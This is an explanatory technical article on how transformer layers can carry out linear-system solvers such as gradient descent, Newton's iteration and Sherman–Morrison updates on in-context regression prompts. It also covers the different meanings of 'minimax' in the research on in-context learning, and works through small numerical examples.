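# How transformers can solve linear systems and min-max problems from their prompts

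## What does it mean for a transformer to run an algorithm on its prompt?

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence of vectors into another, and in which each position can use information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, and today's large language models use it. A trained transformer can adapt to a new task from examples in its prompt, the sequence it receives as input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a language model can translate a French word after seeing a few other French words with their English translations in its prompt.

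Since the weights stay fixed, the network can adapt to the examples only within one forward pass, a single run from input to output. One explanation is that the layers run an algorithm on the examples. The vectors inside the network would hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and each layer, or small group of layers, would compute the next result from the previous one. This idea becomes precise enough to test with two kinds of problem from numerical mathematics: solving a system of linear equations, and finding the balance point of a problem in which one side minimises what the other maximises.

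### The parts of a transformer

The network works on a list of tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one. In the work described here it is usually just a vector of numbers that holds a data point. Write the tokens as h₁, …, h_N. Each layer adds something to every token:

h_j ← h_j + (update from the layer)

With this residual update, a number stored in one coordinate of a token stays there until a later layer changes it, so the tokens can serve as an algorithm's working memory.

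An attention layer builds its update from other tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token into a query q_j = W_Q h_j, a key k_j = W_K h_j and a value v_j = W_V h_j. The inner product of token j's query with token i's key determines how much of value v_i goes into token j. Linear attention uses the raw inner product as the weight:

h_j ← h_j + Σ_i ⟨q_j, k_i⟩ v_i

Softmax attention, the standard form, exponentiates the inner products and rescales them to sum to one:

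h_j ← h_j + Σ_i a_ji v_i, where a_ji = exp(⟨q_j, k_i⟩/√d_k) / Σ_r exp(⟨q_j, k_r⟩/√d_k)

Here d_k is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax weights are positive, so the update is a weighted average of the values. With linear attention, the weights can be negative or large, and the update is a polynomial in the entries of the tokens, which makes it much easier to match with the sums and products of a textbook algorithm. A layer usually contains several attention operations side by side, called "heads", each with its own matrices.

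After attention comes the MLP block, a small network that acts on each token separately:

h_j ← h_j + W₂ max(0, W₁h_j + b₁) + b₂

An attention layer relates all pairs of tokens at once, so a longer prompt does not need more sequential steps. The layers run one after another, so the number of layers, called the depth, limits how many solver steps the transformer can run in sequence.

Theorems about transformers often concern a simplified version of this network. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) drops the softmax, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with the function max(0, t) divided by the number of tokens. Both leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each token after every update in the original design. A construction is an explicit choice of weights with a proof that the network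 then carries out a given algorithm. The proof directly covers only the variant that the paper defines.

### The in-context regression task

Finding out which algorithm a network runs requires a task whose good algorithms are already known. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) supplied the task that most later work uses in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each prompt, they drew a new weight vector w and random inputs x_i, and computed the outputs y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩. They gave the network x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, followed by a query input whose output it had to predict. They trained it on the in-context loss, here the squared error averaged over many prompts and every position in each prompt. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the network's weights can at best store a method for computing the answer, not the answer itself.

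In their main experiment, they drew 20-dimensional inputs and weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, using no text. They divided the squared error by 20, so that a model that always answers zero scores about 1. Least squares, the best possible method on this noiseless task, recovers w exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest inputs, did far worse.

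Memorising the training tasks would not explain the network's accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training to a new w would give an error of around 0.2, hundreds of times the observed error. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors and got an error similar to the first network's, although the best of those vectors would have given about 0.5. With fewer than 20 examples, which are too few to determine w, the network's output varied with the query almost exactly as it should, along the part of w that the examples do determine. So the network computes something close to the right function of its prompt, but these measurements don't show how.

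Later theoretical papers often lay the prompt out differently. Bai and colleagues put each example's x_i and y_i in a single token and give the query a token with a zero in place of its output. After the last layer, the prediction appears where the zero was. In the alternating format of Garg and colleagues, x_i and y_i are separate tokens, so the network must first combine each pair.

### Regression as a linear solve

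Least squares chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ ≥ 0, and minimises

Σ_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)² + λ‖w‖²

Put the inputs into a matrix X, one per row, and the outputs into a vector y. At the minimum the gradient 2Xᵀ(Xw − y) + 2λw is zero, which rearranges to

(XᵀX + λI) w = Xᵀy

This is a linear system Aw = b, with A = XᵀX + λI and b = Xᵀy. Finding w, exactly or approximately, is a linear solve. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses the closed form w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which gives the least-squares solution when λ = 0. If the examples do not span all the dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse, and the usual choice is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

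For example, suppose the input (1, 0) has output 2 and the input (1, 1) has output 5. Then A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), b is (7, 5), and the solution is w = (2, 3). For the query (2, 1), the prediction is 7. The prediction is linear in the query, but it depends on the examples through a matrix inverse. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a network that does ridge regression in context therefore does much more than apply a fixed linear map to its input.

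If the entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², and the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the prediction with the lowest average squared error. This matters when interpreting experiments, because training on noisy linear tasks rewards ridge-like predictions regardless of how the model computes them.

One can solve a linear system directly, by elimination, or by iteration: start from a guess and apply the same update rule repeatedly. A simple rule is

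w ← w + η(b − Aw)

where η is a step size and b − Aw measures how far the current guess is from satisfying the equations. For regression this is gradient descent, and a single attention layer can carry out one such step. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of A by 1 − ημ, where μ is the eigenvalue. If ημ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, the error grows. A step size safe for the largest eigenvalue makes slow progress along the smallest, and the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value of A to the smallest, measures how bad the mismatch is. In the example above κ is about 6.9, and with the best fixed step size each step leaves at most 75 per cent of the error. At κ = 100 the figure is 98 per cent. The ridge penalty helps, since it adds λ to every eigenvalue: λ = 1 brings κ in the example down to 2.6, at the price of a slightly different answer.

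*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the solver in the early regression papers as basically gradient descent, except in one construction by Akyürek and colleagues that updates a matrix inverse for a single example and uses layer normalisation to divide. This is a fair summary of those papers, but other constructions in the field imitate faster, second-order methods.

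### Min-max problems and three uses of "minimax"

A min-max problem is to choose x so as to minimise a quantity that an opponent maximises through y:

min over x, max over y, of f(x, y)

Such problems come from the theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as *Consensus-Based Optimization for Saddle Point Problems* (2022) recounts. A saddle point is a pair (x\*, y\*) from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone:

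f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x and y

In a zero-sum game this is a Nash equilibrium. When each player has finitely many moves and may randomise among them, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that it makes no difference who commits first.

A min-max problem can have a saddle point that simple downhill and uphill steps fail to reach. For example, the function f(x, y) = xy has its only saddle point at (0, 0). *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) explains that if x takes a small step downhill while y takes a small step uphill, the pair moves at right angles to the direction of the saddle point and ends up slightly further away. An iteration that works for a single minimisation can therefore fail on a min-max problem, so a transformer needs steps suited to such problems.

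The word "minimax" has three meanings in the literature on in-context learning, and only one refers to a problem the network solves. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) use it in that sense in *Transformers as Game Players*. Their prompt records the states, moves and rewards so far in a zero-sum game, and the transformer outputs a distribution over the next move. They judge the result by the equilibrium gap, which is the difference between what the maximising player could get with a best response to the other player's strategy and what its own strategy guarantees. The gap is zero at an exact equilibrium.

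In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), the adversary appears only in training. The paper studies classification tasks in which the adversary may shift the query by a limited distance. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over prompts, with the worst allowed shift applied to each. The trained network does no maximisation in its forward pass. In the limit of many examples, the best classifier it could imitate uses the weight vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, rotated to suit the task, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the data and τ grows with the allowed shift. Computing this vector means solving a linear system of the same form as in ridge regression.

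In statistics, the minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee that its error falls, as the number of examples n grows, for the hardest case in a given class of problems. For functions of d variables with smoothness α, the mean squared error can fall no faster than n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples for one variable and 64 times as many for ten. *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (2024) and *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) both use "minimax" in this sense. The construction in the 2026 paper reaches the rate by running gradient descent on a weighted least-squares problem, which does not involve a game.

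### Three claims that need different evidence

"Transformers solve linear systems in context" can mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds such weights, or that a particular trained network uses them.

A construction proves that there are weights with which a transformer runs a given algorithm. It doesn't show that training finds them, and Akyürek and colleagues accordingly describe their theorems as bounds on what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Existence alone is not very informative, because Zhao states a general result that large enough transformers can approximate any continuous rule from prompts to predictions, provided the inputs stay in a bounded region. A specific construction is informative when it needs only a small network. If one step of a solver fits into a few layers of modest width, then a network of realistic size could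 contain the whole solver.

Whether training finds such weights depends on the architecture, the distribution of tasks and the optimiser. Ching and colleagues prove their rate for the weights that minimise the training loss. They note that computing those weights is typically intractable, and they leave the dynamics of training as a separate problem. Kumano analyses these dynamics for a two-layer network and proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, reaches an optimal robust predictor. Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with their own construction in experiments. They also remarked that nobody had shown that training reaches the more elaborate weights of Akyürek and colleagues.

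The claim that a particular network runs a particular algorithm is the hardest to support, because different algorithms can make the same accurate predictions. For example, Gaussian elimination and a long run of gradient descent give the same answer to a well-behaved linear system. Akyürek and colleagues therefore measured how closely a network's predictions match those of known algorithms, and separately tested whether the algorithms' intermediate quantities could be read from the network's activations.

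Another test is to use prompts unlike those in training, since a general least-squares routine should work on them too. Garg and colleagues found their network fairly robust to several such changes, including noisy outputs and queries from a different region than the examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites contrary experiments, in which transformers trained on in-context least squares failed once the prompt distribution shifted, and their behaviour followed the spectrum of the training data. It takes this as a sign of memorisation rather than an algorithm. The failures count against a general least-squares routine, but memorisation is not the only other explanation. An iterative solver whose step size suits the eigenvalues common in training would also fail when the eigenvalues move outside that range, and its behaviour would also follow the training spectrum. Zhao makes the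 related point that learned rescalings of the gradient can speed up a solver on familiar data but make it worse on data with a different covariance.

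## How can one attention layer take a step towards solving a linear system?

Each step of gradient descent on a regression problem computes the error on every example and adds up the corrections. An attention layer also adds up contributions from every token. Von Oswald and colleagues used this similarity to construct weights that make a single linear attention layer's update identical to one gradient step.

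The examples can come from any linear system. Each equation gives one example, with its coefficients as the input x_i and its right-hand side as the output y_i. For instance, the system 2w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 becomes x₁ = (2, 0), y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1), y₂ = 3. If the equations have exactly one solution, least squares finds it. The drawback is that gradient descent then works with XᵀX, whose condition number is the square of X's.

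### Changing the labels instead of the weights

With N examples and one output per input, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)²

One gradient step with step size η changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩) x_i

The tokens hold only the examples, so they have no room for the new w. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by changing the data. After the step, the error on example j is

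⟨w + Δw, x_j⟩ − y_j = ⟨w, x_j⟩ − (y_j − ⟨Δw, x_j⟩)

So keeping the old w and subtracting ⟨Δw, x_j⟩ from y_j gives the same error as moving to the new w. Call the y-entry of a token its label. The layer then has to subtract this amount from the label of token j:

⟨Δw, x_j⟩ = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩) ⟨x_i, x_j⟩

Each term is the product of a number that depends only on token i and an inner product between tokens i and j. Linear attention computes sums of this form, with the inner product as the attention weight and the number as the value.

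### The four matrices

Write each token as e_j = (x_j, y_j), and let w₀ be the weights from which gradient descent starts. Besides the query, key and value matrices, the layer has a projection matrix P, which multiplies the sum before the layer adds it to the token. In block form, with a semicolon between rows, the construction is

W_Q = W_K = [I, 0; 0, 0]

W_V = [0, 0; w₀ᵀ, −1]

P = (η/N) I

The query and key matrices keep the input and erase the label, so q_j = k_j = (x_j, 0). The value matrix computes the current error and puts it in the label position, so v_i = (0, ⟨w₀, x_i⟩ − y_i). Substituting these into the attention update gives

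e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i ⟨q_j, k_i⟩ v_i

= (x_j, y_j + (η/N) Σ_i ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ (⟨w₀, x_i⟩ − y_i))

= (x_j, y_j − ⟨Δw, x_j⟩)

This is an exact identity. The inputs stay as they were, and every label changes by the required amount.

The query token goes through the same update. If it starts as (x_q, −⟨w₀, x_q⟩), where x_q is the input whose output the network must predict, its label becomes −⟨w₀ + Δw, x_q⟩. This is the new prediction with the wrong sign, so a fixed linear map after the last layer multiplies it by −1. Usually w₀ = 0, so the query token's label starts at zero.

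From this starting point, one layer predicts (η/N) Σ_i y_i ⟨x_i, x_q⟩. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies this formula as linear kernel regression, which weights each example's output by the inner product of its input with the query. One step therefore doesn't correct for correlations among the example inputs. The matrix inverse in the least-squares formula makes that correction, which gradient descent approaches only over many steps.

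A trained layer can have different weights from this construction and still compute the same thing. Only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect the output, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. A comparison of the trained weights with the construction needs to account for both kinds of difference.

### Further layers take further steps

After the first layer, the label of example j is y_j − ⟨w₁, x_j⟩, where w₁ is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero. This is the residual, the error in predicting y_j with w₁. The gradient step from w₁ sums the inputs weighted by these residuals, which are already in the label positions, so an identical second layer performs that step. After k layers, example j has the label y_j − ⟨w_k, x_j⟩ and the query has the label −⟨w_k, x_q⟩.

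The system 2w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 shows the arithmetic. Its solution is w = (1, 3), so the correct prediction for the query (1, 1) is 4. Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss, without dividing by N, and a step size of 0.25. The projection matrix is then 0.25 I. The inner product of x₁ with itself is 4, that of x₂ with itself is 1, and that of x₁ with x₂ is 0. The query has inner product 2 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. In the first layer, the labels change as follows:

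- Example 1: 2 − 0.25 × (4 × 2) = 0
- Example 2: 3 − 0.25 × (1 × 3) = 2.25
- Query: 0 − 0.25 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 3) = −1.75

No token contains the weight vector, but gradient descent on the same problem gives the values in the fifth column below.

| Layers | Label of example 1 | Label of example 2 | Label of query | Weights w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | −1.75 | (1, 0.75) | 1.75 |
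| 2 | 0 | 1.6875 | −2.3125 | (1, 1.3125) | 2.3125 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2656 | −2.7344 | (1, 1.7344) | 2.7344 |

The matrix XᵀX has eigenvalues 4 and 1. A step size of 0.25 removes the error along the first coordinate in one layer, because 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. Along the second coordinate, each layer leaves 75 per cent of the error, so the prediction after k layers falls short of 4 by 3 × 0.75ᵏ. This shortfall drops below 0.01 after 20 layers. The best fixed step size for both eigenvalues is 0.4, which leaves 60 per cent of the error after each layer.

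With several layers, the query must not act as an example. In the first layer it would do no harm, because its label and value are both zero. From the second layer on, its label is −⟨w, x_q⟩, which is the residual of an example with input x_q and output 0. If the other tokens could attend to it, the layers would fit this false example along with the real ones. In the worked problem, w would then tend to (5/9, 11/9) and the prediction to about 1.78 instead of 4. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore leave the query token out when they compute keys and values. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) does the same with a mask, a fixed matrix that sets the query's contribution to zero.

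### Storing the weight vector in the tokens

In the transformers that Bai and colleagues construct, every token has spare coordinates for the current weight vector:

h_i = (x_i, y_i, w, 0, 1, t_i)

The zeros are unused space, the 1 is a constant, and the marker t_i is 1 for an example and 0 for the query. All tokens start with w = 0. In each layer, token i combines its own copy of w with the data in token j to get the error ⟨w, x_j⟩ − y_j. This error is the attention weight and the value is a multiple of x_j, so the layer adds up the inputs weighted by their errors and writes the result into the coordinates of w. In von Oswald and colleagues' layer, by contrast, the error is the value and the attention weight compares two inputs.

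Bai and colleagues' ReLU attention cannot produce a negative weight. Errors can have either sign, so the construction splits them between two heads by means of the identity

t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t)

One head handles examples whose prediction is too high, and the other handles those whose prediction is too low. For ridge regression, a third head adds −ηλw, the gradient step for the penalty. The marker t_i subtracts a large enough number from the query's score that max(0, t) returns zero, which keeps the query from acting as an example. A last layer with two heads computes ⟨w, x_q⟩ and writes it where the query's label was.

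Storing w requires somewhat more than 2d coordinates per token for d-dimensional inputs, instead of d + 1, and an extra layer to read out the prediction. But it preserves the original labels, which makes some extensions easier. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks w a little at each step. A layer that stores only residuals would need the original y_j to do this, but it has overwritten them. A spare coordinate for y_j and an MLP block could solve this, but von Oswald and colleagues left regularisation to later work.

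The explicit design is also better suited to the causal attention of language models, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the labels carry the solution, causal attention spoils the second step, because the first example's residual then reflects a gradient computed from that example alone. With an explicit w, the last token can combine its own copy of w with the unaltered data of all earlier examples. Bai and colleagues explain how to adapt their construction to causal attention with small changes.

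### How many layers ridge regression takes

For this design, Bai and colleagues proved a bound on the depth. They minimise

(1/2N) Σ_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Because they average the errors, their λ corresponds to Nλ in the system (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy. The theorem assumes four bounds on the prompt:

- No input is longer than B_x.
- No output is larger in size than B_y.
- The eigenvalues of XᵀX/N lie between α and β.
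- The ridge solution has a norm of at most B_w/2.

Let κ = (β + λ)/(α + λ), and let ε be the error one is willing to accept, smaller than B_xB_w/2. Then there is a transformer made only of attention layers, with at most three heads in each and

L = ⌈2κ ln(B_xB_w / 2ε)⌉ + 1

layers, whose prediction differs from that of exact ridge regression by at most ε. The same weights work for every prompt within the bounds.

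The proof runs gradient descent from zero with step size 1/(β + λ). For squared error, each layer computes one step exactly, so the error ε comes entirely from stopping after finitely many steps. Each additional correct digit requires a fixed number of extra layers, proportional to κ. The number of examples does not appear in the formula. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, α is zero, so without a penalty (λ = 0) κ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite depth. Any positive λ makes κ finite.

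The worked problem meets the conditions with α = 0.5, β = 2 and λ = 0, so κ = 4. The theorem's step size of 1/2 on the averaged loss is equivalent to the 0.25 used above on the summed loss. With B_x = 2, the smallest allowed B_w and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 53 layers, although 20 steps and a readout layer are enough. The proof relies on each step removing only about 12 per cent of the error, but here each step removes 25 per cent. The theorem can therefore overstate the depth a problem needs.

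For other convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss, the error signal is a curve that a few ReLU functions cannot reproduce exactly. Bai and colleagues approximate it with more heads, about 1/ε². They also prove that the layers' small errors at worst add up over the steps, because a gradient step on a convex loss with a suitable step size never moves two weight vectors further apart.

### Building up the inverse one example at a time

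Akyürek and colleagues took a different route to ridge regression, by computing the inverse in the formula w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. They start from four primitive operations and prove that one transformer layer can carry out each of them, approximately but as precisely as desired:

- *mov* copies entries from one token to another.
- *mul* multiplies two matrices stored in the same token.
- *div* divides stored entries by a stored number.
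- *aff* applies a fixed linear map to stored entries and adds a constant.

Their network is closer to a standard transformer, with softmax attention and layer normalisation. To copy from a chosen token, they use position codes that make one inner product so large that softmax puts nearly all its weight there. Multiplication happens in the MLP block, through the curvature of its GeLU function, a smooth relative of max(0, t):

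xy ≈ √(π/2) (GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y))

This is accurate for small numbers. For x = y = 0.1, the formula gives 0.00988 instead of 0.01. The network therefore scales its inputs down first and the result up afterwards. For division, it uses layer normalisation, which divides a token's entries by their standard deviation. If the token contains very large multiples of a number c, the standard deviation is nearly proportional to |c|, so the other entries are divided by roughly a constant multiple of |c|.

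With these operations, Akyürek and colleagues first build a gradient step on a single example. The step chains nine operations, including copying the input next to its output, computing the prediction, subtracting the output and multiplying by the input. The number of layers does not depend on d, and the token width grows in proportion to d. But the number of layers needed for a pass through n examples grows in proportion to n, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' layer handles all the examples at once.

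For the inverse, they use the fact that XᵀX is the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse when one such matrix is added to A:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

Each step divides by a single number, so no step has to invert a matrix. The calculation starts from A = λI, whose inverse is I/λ, and adds the examples one at a time. In the worked problem with λ = 1, the first example changes the inverse from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 1, and the second changes the entries to 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying this inverse by Xᵀy = (4, 3) gives w = (0.8, 1.5), the exact ridge solution. The penalty makes it differ from (1, 3), and a smaller λ brings it closer.

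Akyürek and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers can perform one such update and predict from it, using a chain of 14 operations. Repeating the update for n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n, but in exact arithmetic it then gives the full solution, whatever the condition number κ. The depth needed for gradient descent grows with κ but does not depend on n. Newton's iteration improves an estimate of the whole inverse at every step, so it does not have to process the examples one at a time.

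The inverse also takes up space, since it has d² entries. For 20-dimensional inputs, the stored quantities in Akyürek and colleagues' chain fill about 1,300 coordinates per token, compared with about 80 for their gradient step. Their theorem also doesn't give an explicit bound on the final error. Bai and colleagues list such a bound as one of the improvements in their own construction.

With one input variable, the matrix to be inverted is a single number, so the least-squares formula needs only a division. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses layer normalisation to do this division in a transformer with linear attention, and so approximates the closed-form solution without gradient steps.

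### Assumptions behind the one-layer step

The exact one-layer steps need linear or ReLU attention, because the algebra above fails with softmax weights. They also need x_i and y_i in the same token. For prompts that alternate inputs and outputs, von Oswald and colleagues show that one attention layer can first merge each pair, using position encodings to identify the next token. Bai and colleagues merge the pairs with two causal layers of three heads each.

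Bounds on the data also matter, because Bai and colleagues' layer uses a number in its weights to keep the query from acting as an example. If the data are large enough to outweigh that number, the query can start to act as one.

The penalty λ is also part of the weights, although the best value depends on how noisy the outputs are. Bai and colleagues address this with a larger transformer that runs ridge regression with several penalties in parallel on some of the examples, tests the results on the rest, and uses a solution that does nearly as well as the best. The number of heads grows in proportion to the number of penalties.

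The most restrictive assumption is the fixed step size. Von Oswald and colleagues' matrix P contains η/N, so the weights are set for one prompt length. If a layer built for 10 examples receives 40 similar ones, its sum over the examples is about four times as large, and so is the effective step. Larger inputs have a similar effect. Suppose the first equation of the worked problem is 4w₁ = 4 instead of 2w₁ = 2. The solution is still (1, 3), but the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX rises from 4 to 16. With the step size still at 0.25, each layer multiplies the error in w₁ by −3, and the first three layers give w₁ = 4, −8 and 28.

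## How many layers does an accurate solve need?

Bai and colleagues' bound on the number of layers needed for gradient descent grows like κ ln(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error and κ is the condition number of S = XᵀX. At κ = 100, with one step per layer, gradient descent needs 346 layers to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial size, even with the best fixed step size. Garg and colleagues' transformer had 12 layers. A network of that size can solve ill-conditioned systems accurately only if each layer makes more progress than one step of plain gradient descent.

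### Newton's iteration squares the error

Newton's iteration improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM

The matrix I − MS measures the relative error, and it is zero when M is the exact inverse. After one step it becomes

I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)²

Each step squares the error, so going from six correct digits to twelve takes one more step. The number of steps grows like log₂ κ + log₂ log₂(1/ε), according to *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

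In the two-example problem of the previous section, S is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and Xᵀy = (4, 3). We start from M₀ = S/16, which has diagonal entries 0.25 and 0.0625. The first entry is already correct. The second should be 1, so its relative error starts at 0.9375 and is 0.9375 to the power 2ᵗ after t steps. The table compares this error with the error in the second coordinate of w under gradient descent with step size 0.25.

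| Steps | Newton's iteration | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.879 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.356 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.178 |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 0.133 |

Newton's iteration is behind for the first four steps because its error starts close to 1, and squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it. The second entry of M roughly doubles at each of these steps, from 0.0625 to 0.121, 0.228 and 0.403. It starts at 1/κ² of its correct value, so it needs about 2 log₂ κ doublings, which is four here. After that, the error is small enough that squaring shrinks it quickly.

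A better starting matrix shortens the first phase. With M₀ = I/4, the error after t Newton steps is 0.75 to the power 2ᵗ, which is 0.01 when t = 4. Those t steps give exactly the same w as 2ᵗ steps of gradient descent with step size 0.25.

Newton's iteration also needs a starting scale that suits the data. If M₀ = εS, then ε must be below 2/λ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S. Suppose the first equation is again 4w₁ = 4, so that λ = 16, but the weights still set M₀ = S/16. The error in the first entry is then −15, and each step squares it, giving 225 and then 50,625. With gradient descent, the error only tripled at each layer. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) shows that in low-precision arithmetic, taking more steps does not necessarily improve the inverse.

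### One Newton step in two attention layers

Let H be the matrix whose columns are the tokens, and let V, K and Q be the matrices whose columns are their values, keys and queries. One head of linear attention then adds VKᵀQ to H. This is a product of three matrices, like the term MSM in Newton's rule.

Giannou and colleagues use this to invert any d × d matrix A. Their network has d tokens with 4d entries each, which together hold four d × d blocks:

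(M, A, 0, I)

Token j holds the jth column of each block. The zeros are working space. The identity matrix I fills the unused place when a head has to multiply only two matrices. Two layers then carry out one Newton step:

| Layer and head | Values | Keys | Queries | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A, sent to block 3 | I | M | Block 3 becomes AM |
| Layer 2, head 1 | M, sent to block 1 | I | −AM | Subtracts MAM from block 1 |
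| Layer 2, head 2 | M, sent to block 1, and −AM, sent to block 3 | I | I | Adds M to block 1 and clears block 3 |

The tokens now hold (2M − MAM, A, 0, I). This is the same layout as before, so the next two layers can repeat the step with the same weights.

If A is symmetric, one layer is enough. One head takes −M as its values, A as its keys and M as its queries, and adds −MAᵀM, which equals −MAM. The other head adds M. In regression the matrix to invert is S, which is always symmetric.

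For a full regression problem, Giannou and colleagues use a transformer with 3 + T layers, where T is the number of Newton steps, and tokens with 4d + 3 entries. The prompt initially contains three identity blocks, a block with the inputs x_i, and single rows for the query, the outputs and the prediction. The first layer multiplies the inputs together and replaces two of the identity blocks with εS and S. The next T layers run Newton's iteration. The last two layers multiply the result, M_T, by the query, the inputs and the outputs to get the prediction x_qᵀM_T Xᵀy.

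In the two-example problem, seven Newton steps bring the prediction within 0.01 of the correct value, 4, for a total of ten layers. Gradient descent needs 20 layers with step size 0.25 and 11 with the better step size of 0.4. Newton's iteration therefore has very little advantage at κ = 4, but its advantage grows with κ.

The network needs extra memory because it has to store matrices as well as vectors, but the layout spreads them over many tokens. For 20-dimensional inputs, each token has 83 entries, whereas Akyürek and colleagues' construction, which keeps the whole inverse in one token, needs about 1,300 entries per token. An earlier general-purpose design by Giannou and others took thirteen layers for each Newton step.

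These constructions are also relevant to trained networks. Fu and colleagues (2023) argued that trained transformers resemble Newton's iteration more than gradient descent, and *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) derives a form of Newton's iteration from the weights of a trained linear transformer.

### Solvers as polynomials

Each gradient step multiplies by S once. If the solver starts from zero, its estimate after k steps is a combination of b, Sb, S²b and so on up to Sᵏ⁻¹b, where b = Xᵀy. The set of all such combinations is called a Krylov subspace. The step sizes η₁, …, η_k determine which combination the solver reaches. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue μ, the fraction of the error that remains is

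q(μ) = (1 − η₁μ)(1 − η₂μ) … (1 − η_kμ)

This is a polynomial of degree k that equals 1 at μ = 0. A good solver makes it small at every eigenvalue of S, and the number of layers needed depends on what can be assumed about S when the weights are set.

If the eigenvalues are always 4 and 1, two layers with step sizes 1/4 and 1 solve the system exactly, because q is zero at both eigenvalues. In the worked problem, the first layer leaves the two examples with labels 0 and 2.25 and the query with −1.75. The second layer then gives:

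- Example 2: 2.25 − 1 × (1 × 2.25) = 0
- Query: −1.75 − 1 × (2 × 0 + 1 × 2.25) = −4

The prediction is 4, which is correct. The same two layers can do badly with other eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 2 leaves half the error, and an eigenvalue of 9 makes the error ten times larger. Kumano uses a related construction for robust classification, in which the layers handle the relevant eigenvalues one after another.

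If S is the same in every prompt, a single layer is enough, because its weights can contain S⁻¹ as a preconditioner. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) found that extra layers don't help trained linear attention when the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt and the prompts are very long. When the covariance is rotated at random from prompt to prompt, depth helps even with unlimited examples. They also found that weights suited to one covariance fail on others. In the two-dimensional example, if the weights contain the inverse of diag(4, 1) but S changes to diag(1, 4), each layer multiplies the error in the first coordinate by 0.75 and the error in the second by −3, so the second error grows with depth.

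Often the weights must work for any eigenvalues in some range. The best q is then a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which stays as small as possible over the whole range. For eigenvalues between 1 and 4, the two best step sizes are about 0.28 and 0.69, which leave at most 22 per cent of the error. Two steps of size 0.4 leave up to 36 per cent. For large κ, the depth grows like √κ ln(1/ε) with the Chebyshev steps, instead of κ ln(1/ε) with equal steps.

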